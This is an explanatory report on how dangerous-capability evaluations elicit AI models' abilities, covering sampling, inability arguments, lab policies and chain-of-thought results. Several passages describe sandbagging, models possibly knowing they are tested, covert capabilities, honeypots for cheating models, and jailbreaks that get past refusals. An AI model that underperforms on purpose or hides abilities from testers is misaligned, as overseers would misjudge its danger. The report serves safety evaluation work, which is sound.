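# Elicitation in dangerous-capability evaluations: chain-of-thought prompting, best-of-N sampling and the cost of leaving them out

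## What a dangerous-capability evaluation measures and what elicitation is

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that would enable severe harm, even if it tends not to do them. AI developers run these tests on their most capable models, usually before release, and government institutes and independent research groups run them too. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) lists nine dangerous abilities, including cyberattacks, weapons acquisition, persuasion and self-proliferation, which is the ability to escape the developer's systems and keep running elsewhere. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy under which the company tests its models, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

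The score on such a test depends on both the model and elicitation, which is the prompting, sampling, tools, training and compute that testers use to bring out the model's best performance. A model that fails when given only a bare question may succeed with a command line, more time and several attempts. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests models for dangerous autonomous abilities, wants the final score to reflect what a model could do after a plausible amount of post-training enhancement, meaning any improvement made after the main training, from a better prompt to further training on examples.

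### How a model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The text it starts from is the prompt: the instructions, the task and whatever else the tester puts in. From the prompt the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary. Software then turns the scores into probabilities,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

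draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. This drawing is sampling. The number $T$, the temperature, sets how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. If only two tokens compete, with scores of 2 and 1, the first comes up 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5.

A single different token near the start of an answer can change the rest of it. Given the same hacking exercise twice, a model may begin one attempt by scanning the server for open connections and the other by guessing passwords, and perhaps only one of these approaches works. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most likely token, doesn't entirely remove this randomness. METR reports that success can vary widely between repeated runs with the same prompt and software, even at temperature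 zero.

A run is one attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final answer, including every command the model issues. Testers usually limit it with a token budget, the number of tokens the model may use. A model on the right track when the budget runs out gets the same score as one that made no progress, so a small budget produces low scores. METR recommends a budget of at least twice what it would cost to pay a person for the same work. For a task that takes a $100-an-hour specialist three hours, that is at least $600 of computing.

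### The parts of an evaluation

Suppose a developer is about to release a model and needs to know whether it could help criminals break into company networks. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

The testers start with a threat model, a description of who might do harm and how. In their threat model, a small gang with ordinary programming skills pays for access to the AI model like any other customer and plans to hold companies' data to ransom. A different threat model would need different tests. METR's protocol, for instance, targets AI systems that can carry out a harmful project from start to finish without waiting for a person. METR warns that this protocol would miss a model that is dangerous because it gives good advice to someone trying to engineer a pandemic.

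The testers can't let the model attack a real company, so for the task they build a small network with no internet connection, put an outdated web server on it and hide a random string of characters in a file on that server. The model succeeds if it reports the string, which would take a specialist about three hours. This stand-in for a real attack leaves things out, most obviously a security team that notices and responds.

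The testers also have to choose among the developer's versions of the model, which include the one customers will get, earlier ones, and perhaps a variant that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. They choose that variant. For elicitation, they connect it to a command line, write a prompt that explains the goal and the tools, set the token budget, and try out changes on practice tasks until the scores stop rising. Then they run the model on the real task ten times.

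To score the runs, a program searches each answer for the string and finds it in four of the ten. Someone then reads the six failed runs and finds that the command line crashed in two of them. METR's guidelines let testers fix such a bug and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. The testers rerun both, one succeeds, and the score rises to five out of ten. Ten runs is still a very small sample, so the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate extends from about 19% to 81%. If a developer needs to show that a model falls below a threshold, METR advises repeating the whole set of tasks until the confidence interval lies below that threshold, with a correction for stopping early, or else treating the model as above it.

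A real evaluation combines many tasks, and its designers have to choose how to combine them. METR's protocol sorts tasks into levels by how long a skilled person needs to complete them. Level 0 holds tasks of one to four minutes, and each further level holds tasks four times as long, up to level 6 with 64 to 256 hours. Testers average the success rates within each level and add the averages to get $L$, which they convert into a time horizon in hours, $H = 4^L/60$. A model with success rates of 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% on levels 0 to 4, and none above, gets $L = 3.34$ and a horizon of about 1.7 hours.

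The developer compares the result with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards. Policies mostly describe these thresholds in words rather than as test scores. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cybersecurity describes a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. No single test measures that, so OpenAI sets scores in advance on its automated tests and treats meeting them as a sign that a model may have reached the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also describes its thresholds in words, and acknowledges that Anthropic cannot yet give much advance detail on which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed them.

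People make the final decision. At OpenAI, the scores go into a Capabilities Report for an internal Safety Advisory Group, which can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper testing. The company's leadership can accept or reject the group's safeguard recommendations. At Anthropic, staff experts draft a Risk Report, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer rule on it. Doubt can be enough to trigger safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company has treated models as over a threshold because it could not rule that out. OpenAI's procedure may soon change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

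In the invented example, a smaller token budget or an unnoticed crash would have lowered the same model's score. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes the general point that testers can get a different score from an unchanged model if they change the elicitation, the scoring rule, the assumed threat or the sampling method. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, concludes that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation behind it is a claim about one testing configuration.

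### The standard methods

Testers use a fairly settled set of techniques, most of which appear in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), or in METR's guidelines.

- Few-shot prompting: the tester puts worked examples of the task into the prompt.
- Chain-of-thought prompting: the tester asks or shows the model to write out intermediate reasoning before its answer.
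- Best-of-N sampling: the tester draws N attempts and keeps the best, as chosen by a checker, a scoring model or a person.
- Scaffolds: software around the model gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act.
- Multi-agent set-ups: several copies of the model criticise one another's work or debate the answer.
- Fine-tuning: the tester trains the model a little further, for instance to follow instructions and use its tools properly.
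- Larger compute budgets: the tester lets the model use more tokens on each attempt.

METR's minimum for elicitation is chain-of-thought reasoning, a command line whose output the model can read, and some way to handle tasks too long for the model's context window. How much more elicitation is needed depends on the threat model. AISI points out that malicious users differ in elicitation skill, subject knowledge and the computing power they can pay for. Testers are trying to estimate the best performance that a specified actor could get from the model with specified resources.

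### Capability and propensity

Elicitation is part of measuring what a model can do. Shevlane and colleagues assigned what a model tends to do, its propensity, to a separate class of tests, which they called alignment evaluations. Their reason for measuring capability on its own is a rule of thumb that treats a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its training has gone wrong. Even a well-behaved model can meet this standard, because a criminal could misuse it.

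*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference, makes the same distinction between capability tests, which establish whether a hazard exists, and propensity tests, which help to establish how likely it is to cause harm. In a capability test, the tester asks outright for the dangerous act and helps the model carry it out, whereas a propensity test has to leave the model a choice, because a model that does harm on instruction has mainly shown that it follows instructions. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests propensity by giving models access to dangerous tools and examining whether they would use them under pressure.

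Propensity can still distort a capability score. OpenAI uses the term sandbagging for a model's ability and tendency to respond to a test in a way that differs significantly from how it performs under real conditions. If a model does badly on purpose, the tester will mistake that tendency for a lack of skill. OpenAI plans to find elicitation that overcomes the sandbagging or, failing that, to assume a cautious upper estimate of what the model would have scored without it.

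### Refusals and safeguards

Refusal, a much more ordinary behavior, has the same effect. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a model that refuses a hacking task scores zero on it, just as if it had tried and failed. If a model would solve half of the tasks it attempted but refuses 40% of the time, it scores 30% (0.6 × 0.5) instead of 50%. METR classes ethical refusals as "spurious failures", meaning failures unrelated to underlying ability, and expects a small amount of fine-tuning to remove them. Its list of spurious failures also includes cases where a model wrongly insists that it cannot use the internet, or does part of a task and suggests that somebody else finish it.

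This is why testers often use a version of the model that developers have trained not to refuse. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds in the relevant tests, using the highest-capability settings and the best scaffolds available.

The version of a model that customers use, which refuses dangerous requests, gives a realistic score only as long as its refusals hold. A thief who steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can train the refusals away, and so can anyone if the developer publishes the weights. Ordinary users can look for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer in spite of its training. A developer that tests the refusing version may also conclude that the model is incapable and see no need to check how well the refusals hold up, even though they were the only reason for the low score.

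Testers use a separate test to measure whether safeguards hold up, attacking the protected model and counting how often they get through. Both capability and safeguard tests can involve jailbreaks. An outside tester without access to a non-refusing version of the model may use a jailbreak to reach the underlying capability, while a safeguard tester studies the jailbreak itself. OpenAI reports the findings separately, in a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report.

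OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes all of these tests for one model, Astra. To measure its cyber capability, OpenAI had it write exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws, and had experts test it against a hardened browser and operating system. These capability scores came from a special access tier for security work, not the default product. To test the safeguards, OpenAI counted how many jailbreak attempts the model refused. To measure propensity, it built "honeypots", very hard or impossible exercises in which the model could cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure, and watched for attempts. Based on the capability tests, OpenAI placed Astra at "Critical", its highest cyber threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records the release two days later, with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

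### Eliciting and teaching

If testers fine-tune a model and its score goes up, they may have uncovered an ability or created one. Training on solutions to the test tasks clearly teaches the model, and METR's guidelines rule it out both during the model's main training and afterwards. Testers instead do their tuning on a separate set of practice tasks. Answers can also reach a model by accident, when its training data includes pages that discuss a public test. OpenAI suspected this had happened with one of its exploit benchmarks for Astra and built a replacement from 20 vulnerabilities that had become public more recently.

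METR distinguishes spurious failures from real limitations partly by how easily they can be fixed. A spurious failure can be corrected with a bug fix, a little training data or a better scaffold, and the same fix works on nearly any kind of task, so the model probably had the skill already. If the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept, there is no obvious fix, and METR treats the failure as a real limitation. Testers should still try to train away such failures on the practice tasks, but they must not fix any that appear in the final test. METR puts trade-offs in a separate category. For example, a model may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, and telling it to hurry would help on that task but hurt on others.

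METR described these working rules as informed guesses. It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that failures fall into such groups. METR also notes that sorting mistakes can make the score too high, if testers excuse a real limitation as spurious, or too low, if they treat a spurious failure as a real limitation.

How much the line matters again depends on the threat model. The gang in the invented case can only send prompts, so counting a skill that the testers had to train into the model would overstate what the gang could get. Someone who holds the weights can train the model on whatever they like. If a developer plans to publish the weights, the skills an attacker could add are part of the danger, so OpenAI's framework has testers include fine-tuning in that situation.

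## From a low score to a claim that a model cannot do something

A success on a dangerous-capability test is much stronger evidence than a failure. If a model breaks into a practice server and reports the string hidden there, it can do that task, and later failures don't change this. If it doesn't find the string, it might still have succeeded with a different prompt, other tools, a larger token budget or more attempts. A score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

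Let $s(e)$ be the model's true success rate on a task when testers use elicitation method $e$. The best rate available from a whole set of methods $E$ is

$$C(E) = \max_{e \in E} s(e).$$

Testers who try one method from the set can estimate $s(e)$, which cannot be higher than $C(E)$ and may be far lower. Trying other methods can raise the best rate they have found but cannot lower it.

A score is a lower bound on a model's ability only if the successes are real. A model that remembers the answer from its training data, or finds a bug in the scoring program, scores above its ability, so testers have to read the successful runs as well as the failed ones.

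Repeating a failed test guards against bad luck, but not against a faulty setup. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of ten failures in a row is $(1-p)^{10}$, which drops below 5% only when $p$ is above about 26%. A model that fails ten times might therefore still succeed one time in four. After a hundred failures, that threshold falls to about 3%, but only for the setup tested. If the command line was broken, even a thousand failed runs don't show whether the model could hack a server with a working one.

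### Three meanings of "ceiling"

Someone who claims to have found a model's ceiling might mean:

- the best performance that any method could ever extract, including methods nobody has invented;
- the best performance that a stated actor could extract with stated resources;
- the performance of the product as shipped, with its default settings, refusals and filters.

The same model can fall on either side of a threshold depending on what "cannot" means. Suppose that the developer calls for stronger safeguards once a model solves the server task in 20% of runs. The version that customers get usually refuses, and solves the task in 3% of runs. The invented gang has a jailbreak from the internet, a free scaffold and a few hundred dollars for each attempt, and succeeds in 14%. A well-funded laboratory that has the weights and spends three months training the model succeeds in 55%. The highest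 success rate that any method could reach is therefore at least 55%, but its exact value is unknown.

This model is below the threshold if we measure what the gang could do with it, but well above if we measure what any method could do. A developer that keeps the weights secure and worries mainly about gangs can reasonably use the first measure, but one that publishes the weights can't, because other people can then repeat the laboratory's work. The 3% is the wrong number in either case. If the threshold were 10% instead of 20%, a developer relying on the 3% would have cleared a model that the gang could use.

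Nobody can measure the most that any method could extract from a model, and the product's score depends on its refusals. A safety decision should be based on the most that the actor could get from the model, so this report uses the word in that sense from here on. Anthropic took this approach in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has since replaced. The company considered what a model could do with "widely accessible" enhancements, meaning those within reach of a moderately resourced group that has no confidential information and doesn't build large amounts of custom infrastructure.

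Testers can put an upper limit on what the actor could get from the model only if their own methods are at least as good as the actor's, so in practice they try to use better ones. If they use a version of the model that never refuses, fine-tune it, spend more than the gang could afford and still get only 18%, the gang will probably do no better. This conclusion depends on an argument that the testers' methods are at least as good as the gang's, which the test can't confirm.

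### The inability argument

A developer makes an inability argument when it reasons that a model is safe to release because tests show that it cannot do the dangerous task. The argument needs four premises:

- The tasks represent the threat.
- The model tried.
- The elicitation matched what the actor could do.
- Better methods will not arrive before the next test.

Anthropic's 2024 policy required the company to map the most likely and serious threats, run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the skills those threats require, and demonstrate that researchers could not elicit useful enough results even with resources comparable to an attacker's. The company also had to forecast how far scores would rise with more training and elicitation before the next round of tests. If it could not show that the model was below a threshold, it would act as though the model had passed it.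 Anthropic expected that it might have to do this for long periods with models that had not been shown to be close to a threshold.

The argument works only if all four of its premises are true. A developer that is 90% sure of each, and whose doubts are independent, should be about 66% sure that all four hold ($0.9^4$). If one is false, the model may still be harmless, but the tests no longer show that it is.

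**Do the tasks represent the threat?** Song and colleagues explain that good standardised tests are hard to build because research benchmarks don't capture the complexity of the real world. A low score is weaker evidence that a model can't help with a crime if the test is harder than the crime. The practice server might run fully updated software when many of the gang's targets don't. The model might have to work alone in the test, whereas members of the gang could take over when it gets stuck. The gang might also ignore servers and use the model to write convincing emails to a company's employees.

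Developers can deal with a test that is too hard by choosing tasks that are clearly easier than the real thing. Anthropic did this for its AI research threshold, which described a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, or dramatically accelerate AI scaling. Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic could rule this out by showing that a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours, because a model that fails at those won't replace a researcher. But models eventually pass an easy test. Passing doesn't mean a model is dangerous, but the developer loses its evidence that it isn't. Easier tasks also don't help with a threat that nobody thought of. Anthropic promised a compelling case that it had left out no threat carrying substantial risk, and it had to rely on expert judgement to make that case.

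A model can also score zero because it refuses or its tools crash, but testers can mostly fix these problems. Anthropic committed to testing models without their safety training, fine-tuning them to, at a minimum, follow instructions, use tools and refuse less, and checking during testing that poor results came from the model rather than the test. It is harder to rule out that a model might underperform on purpose, since a faked mistake can look like a real one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes.

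**Did the testers' elicitation match the actor's?** Users have much more time than testers. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model, for the assessment summarised in September, while customers can experiment for as long as a model is on sale. Customers also far outnumber testers and share what works, so a gang with no talent for elicitation can use a good scaffold that a stranger has posted.

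Testers have some advantages, including versions of the model that don't refuse, the ability to fine-tune them, and specialists who do this work full time. But they can't spend as much effort as all the users combined, so they have to extrapolate. Under Anthropic's 2024 standard, researchers should have enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers, who might use scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting. Extrapolation is reasonable when scores rise smoothly with effort, but it would miss a trick that suddenly made the task possible.

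**Will better methods arrive before the next test?** Even a test that perfectly matches the gang's methods goes out of date. If somebody publishes a better scaffold, the gang might go from 14% to 24% with the same model, and the developer's old result would understate the danger. Anthropic planned a full reassessment whenever a model had four times the effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) of the last one it had fully assessed, or whenever six months' worth of new fine-tuning and elicitation methods had built up. It used months because it couldn't measure how much those methods added, and it admitted that estimating their future effects was very difficult.

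The best reply is to test often, because a forecast for the next three months is easier to defend than one for three years. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months under its newer policy, according to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. But frequent testing helps only if the developer can act on bad results. A developer can add safeguards to a model on its own servers, or withdraw it, but can't recall published or stolen weights. Anthropic's 2024 policy therefore left some margin in case someone stole a model in the months after testing and improved it.

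### Methods that nobody has thought of

In an online forum discussion of Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, a commenter questioned the company's promise to test with the best elicitation techniques it knew of at the time. The commenter pointed out that if no tester had thought of trying chain-of-thought prompting, the tests might have missed capabilities, and asked what guaranteed that testers weren't still overlooking something similar.

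The commenter was less worried about tasks left out of the evaluation than about missing elicitation methods. Demanding skills may be closely correlated, in which case a model that is weak on the tested tasks will probably be weak on the untested ones too. But one elicitation method may be much better than the others, and a tester who doesn't know of it will get low scores on every task.

A defender of the policies replied that effective capability testing was mostly solved in theory and only needed to be implemented well. The commenter answered that this was true only of testing with current methods, and that where the danger is misuse, testers would need methods as effective as any developed later.

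The commenter is logically right that failures with known methods, however many, cannot rule out success with an unknown one. Few other things could. One is missing information, since no prompt will get a model to recite a password it has never seen. But dangerous projects are mostly long combinations of ordinary skills, and a model with a search tool can look up much of what it doesn't know. A sufficiently good understanding of the model's internal workings might also show that an ability was absent, but both sides of the forum discussion accepted that nobody yet knew how to test for such understanding.

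The remaining option is to claim less. Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic asked whether a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances" in widely accessible enhancements. A discovery as useful as chain-of-thought prompting would presumably count as a surprising advance, so the claim didn't cover the commenter's case. This is honest, but it leaves more to be done after release. The gang can read about a new method and copy the prompt without having to invent anything. A developer that relies on a model's inability therefore has to watch for new methods, retest old models when one appears, and leave a margin below the threshold for gains that arrive before it can react.

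### How much weight the argument carried in 2026

Limited capability is no longer a reason to think the risk is low for some abilities, such as Astra's skill at cyberattacks. In the autumn of 2026, it was still the main reason for thinking the risk was low for harm that a model might do on its own initiative.

Anthropic's August Risk Report covers this danger under the heading "Misalignment in high-stakes settings". A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developer didn't intend. Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which roughly means skill at doing harm unnoticed. Its other claims mostly concern how likely the models are to be misaligned and whether safeguards would limit the damage. In this threat model, the AI model itself would cause the harm, so the relevant upper limit on capability is what it could do with the tools and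 computing power that Anthropic's staff give it.

In their October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave as their best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

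The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote, though it redacted nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. Still, their agreement about the risk depends heavily on the inability argument, so the quality of the evidence for limited capability matters a great deal.

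In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in the Risk Report, 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. But the model solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously tested could solve, and METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to set a bound by testing alone. It still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR based this judgment on the model's errors during the tests, the trend from earlier models and a little information from Anthropic, rather than on low scores. The model had sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and it had chosen poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. For Mythos 5.1, METR relied even more on the developer, using scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and a staff interview,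 supplemented by a few tests of its own.

Expert judgement of this kind can be sound, but outsiders have trouble checking it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models automating research was very low.

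Models were also getting closer to the threshold. Anthropic gave the reviewers extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. The reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. An inability argument for the next models will therefore have a smaller margin for error, and testers will find that margin harder to estimate.

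## Few-shot examples and chain-of-thought prompting

When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in May 2020, testers got better answers from language models by including examples of the task in the prompt. In January 2022, Google researchers introduced chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples also show the reasoning steps. It more than tripled the score of one of their largest models on a test of school mathematics. Anyone who had tested that model with ordinary examples would have badly underestimated its mathematical ability.

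### What examples tell a model

Brown, Mann and colleagues tested GPT-3 under three conditions in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one worked example, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as fit, typically 10 to 100. The examples are part of the text the model continues from. They don't change its weights, so they don't carry over to the next prompt. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the questions correctly zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot.

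Examples from a quiz show what kind of answer the tester wants, though they can't supply the answers to its other questions. Brown and colleagues say the zero-shot condition, which gives no examples, is sometimes "unfairly hard" because even a person may not know what format to use. Someone asked to make a table of world records for the 200 metres doesn't know which columns to include until they see a sample row. Examples can also convey a standard that is hard to put into words, such as how negative a product review must be to count as one star instead of two.

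Format alone can account for most of a score. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) tested an OpenAI model on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. The model scored 12.7% with one closing phrase to draw out the answer and 54.3% with another, "The answer is". Random guessing would get about half the questions right, so the lower score almost certainly reflects answers that the scoring program couldn't read.

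Few-shot examples help much more on some tasks than on others. In a comparison of 12 models, *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) reports an average gain of 23.9 percentage points on news texts and only 3.4 on legal ones. One model, Llama 3.3 70B, got worse on both.

### One question, four prompts

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, illustrated their method with a simple problem. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many does it have now? A tester could put this to a model in several ways:

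- Directly: the prompt contains the problem and nothing else.
- With an example: the prompt begins with a similar problem, in which Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys two cans of 3, and gives the answer, 11. In the illustration, the model followed the format and answered 27.
- With an example that includes reasoning: the tennis-ball problem now comes with its working (two cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11). The model worked through the apples in the same way, from 23 − 20 = 3 to 3 + 6 = 9, and got the right answer.
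- With an instruction: the prompt contains the apple problem and the words "Let's think step by step", without any example. Kojima and colleagues introduced this version four months later.

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. If it answers the apple problem at once, it has to get from 23, 20 and 6 to 9 while computing a single token. If it writes out the steps, it can spread the work over many tokens, and the intermediate result, 3, becomes part of the text it reads when it computes the next one. The chance of a correct answer $y^*$ to a question $x$ is then

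$$P(y^*) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y^* \mid x, z),$$

where $z$ stands for each chain of reasoning that the model might write. Reasoning helps if the chains that the model tends to write make the right answer more likely. It hurts if they tend to contain mistakes that the answer then inherits.

Wei and colleagues tested whether the extra computation from writing more tokens was enough by itself to improve answers. They had models write a row of dots before answering, matched in length to the equation needed to solve the problem, and this made little difference to performance. Reasoning written after the answer didn't help either. Writing only an equation helped on problems with one or two steps but not much on harder ones. So, at least in those models, the extra tokens helped because they contained intermediate results.

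### The founding results

For their main experiments, Wei and colleagues wrote out eight problems with full reasoning and put them in front of every question. They used the same eight for four of their five mathematics benchmarks. The largest gains came on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that take several steps. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, scored 17.9% with ordinary examples and 56.9% with examples that included reasoning. When other people wrote the reasoning in their own style, the results varied somewhat, but every version clearly beat ordinary examples.

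Kojima and colleagues then dropped the examples. They first added "Let's think step by step" to the question and let the model write, then fed the reasoning back with a second prompt that asked for the final answer. Their results for one OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, allow a comparison of all four prompts on GSM8K and on MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems:

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
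|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight examples with answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight examples with reasoning | 93.0% | 48.7% |

The five-word instruction improved the model's performance far more than eight examples without reasoning did. A tester who had carefully prepared such examples would still have missed most of what the model could do.

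Both papers also reported limits. In 2022, chain-of-thought prompting helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more, because smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. It added little or nothing on one-step problems. The instruction lowered the score on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, from 68.8% to 64.6%.

### Where the gains hold

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons between chain-of-thought prompting and direct answers from 110 papers. Chain-of-thought prompting raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with chain-of-thought prompting and 56.1 without. They found the same pattern when they ran 14 models on 20 datasets. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam,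 as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output.

Sprague and colleagues separated planning a solution from carrying it out and found that written reasoning helped mainly with carrying it out. Models did better still when they handed the plan to a specialised solver, so on some tasks a tester who adds reasoning but no tools still underestimates what the model can do.

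These results don't show that testers can safely leave step-by-step reasoning out of a biology or cybersecurity test. It may not change scores much on a quiz about virus facts, but working out dilutions or tracing how data moves through a program takes many dependent steps, much like the tasks where reasoning raised scores the most. The averages also come from models released by 2024, before most reasoning models.

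In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They asked each question 25 times under each prompt. Among models without built-in reasoning, prompting for step-by-step thinking instead of a direct answer raised average accuracy by 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The smallest gain in this group, 4.4% for GPT-4o-mini, wasn't statistically significant. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, gained about 3%, and a third, Gemini 2.5 Flash, lost 3.3%.

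The "decreasing value" in the title is mostly a judgement about whether the improvement justifies the extra time. Step-by-step prompts made reasoning models take 20–80% longer to respond, for very little improvement. The delay matters to a business answering thousands of customers, but much less to a tester who needs to rule out a dangerous ability. Meincke and colleagues also found that the prompts made some models less consistent. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, got 17.2% fewer questions right in all 25 attempts. An attacker who can check the results may not need the model to be right every time.

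### Models that reason without being asked

Meincke and colleagues noticed that many models wrote out some reasoning without being told to. By 2026 this had become a serious problem for measuring the effect of chain-of-thought prompting. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of getting a direct answer. They either asked the model for the answer alone, or forced a direct answer by writing its opening themselves and stopping the model at most 16 tokens later.

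The measured gain from chain-of-thought prompting differed greatly depending on whether models were asked or forced to answer without working. The most accurate model tested was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from China, run with its reasoning mode off. On competition mathematics problems, it gained 2.7 points over the answers it gave when asked to skip the working, and 16.0 points over the forced answers. The first gain was small because the model had ignored the request and written a long answer to 79% of the questions. A panel of 29 smaller models answered grade-school problems at length about a third of the time, even when the instruction forbade any working "under any circumstances".

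Forgetting to ask for reasoning may now lower a model's score by only a few points, but a setup that prevents reasoning can lower it by many more. A tester can easily build such a setup by accident, for example by limiting the model to a few tokens on multiple-choice questions because the answer is a single letter.

Ordinary few-shot examples can discourage models from reasoning before they answer. When Ariel and colleagues put five solved problems before each question, with answers but no working, the share of long answers on GSM8K fell from 43.7% to 4.0%, and accuracy fell by 5.67 points. When the models were forced to answer without reasoning, the same examples raised accuracy by 2.87 points. The examples were slightly useful, but they also led the models to skip their working.

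Reasoning models take this change further, because their developers train them to reason at length before they answer. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) compared an early reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview, with GPT-4 on MedQA, a set of American medical licensing questions. GPT-4 scored 78.9% when given only the questions and 90.2% with a method that combined examples, written reasoning and a vote over several answers. Given only the questions, o1-preview scored 96.0%.

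According to Ariel and colleagues, users can no longer turn off reasoning in the flagship models of three leading developers. But a tester who uses a low effort setting or token limit can still get much less reasoning than the model is capable of.

### Reasoning effort

Many developers let users choose how much a model reasons, typically on a scale from "none" or "low" to "extra high" or "max". A higher setting generally makes the model write more reasoning tokens. When the model acts as an agent (carrying out a task through many steps and commands), it may also plan more and use tools more often. The setting doesn't change the underlying model, so testing its capabilities at low effort makes the same mistake as leaving out chain-of-thought prompting.

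Testing a model at low effort can greatly understate what it can do. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026) compares models' analysis of data from particle-physics experiments with an expert's. It reports that, on one task, Claude Opus 5.5 never scored above 11% of the expert reference in three sessions at low effort, but averaged 36% at medium, 49% at high and 38% at max. The three medium sessions ranged from 8% to 89%, so the differences between the upper settings could easily be due to chance. A session at max cost $69 on average. The invented gang could afford that with a few hundred dollars for each attempt, so a low-effort test would not measure what the gang could get from the model.

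On long data-analysis tasks for businesses, *Argo-Bench* (2026) found that Claude and GPT-6 models improved with each increase in reasoning effort. The last step, from high to extra high, added between 1.9 and 11.5 points. But Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max did slightly worse above medium. Qwen sometimes reasoned for so long that it filled its context window, the most text a model can handle at once.

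More effort can also make a model clearly worse. *CaveBench* (2026) tests whether models can work out what is happening in physical systems from images. Going from low to high effort raised one model, Sol, from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered Gemini from 15.5% to 8.0%. Sol improved from 40% to 100% on pendulums but fell from 70% to 50% on a task about stress in transparent materials, with only ten runs of each.

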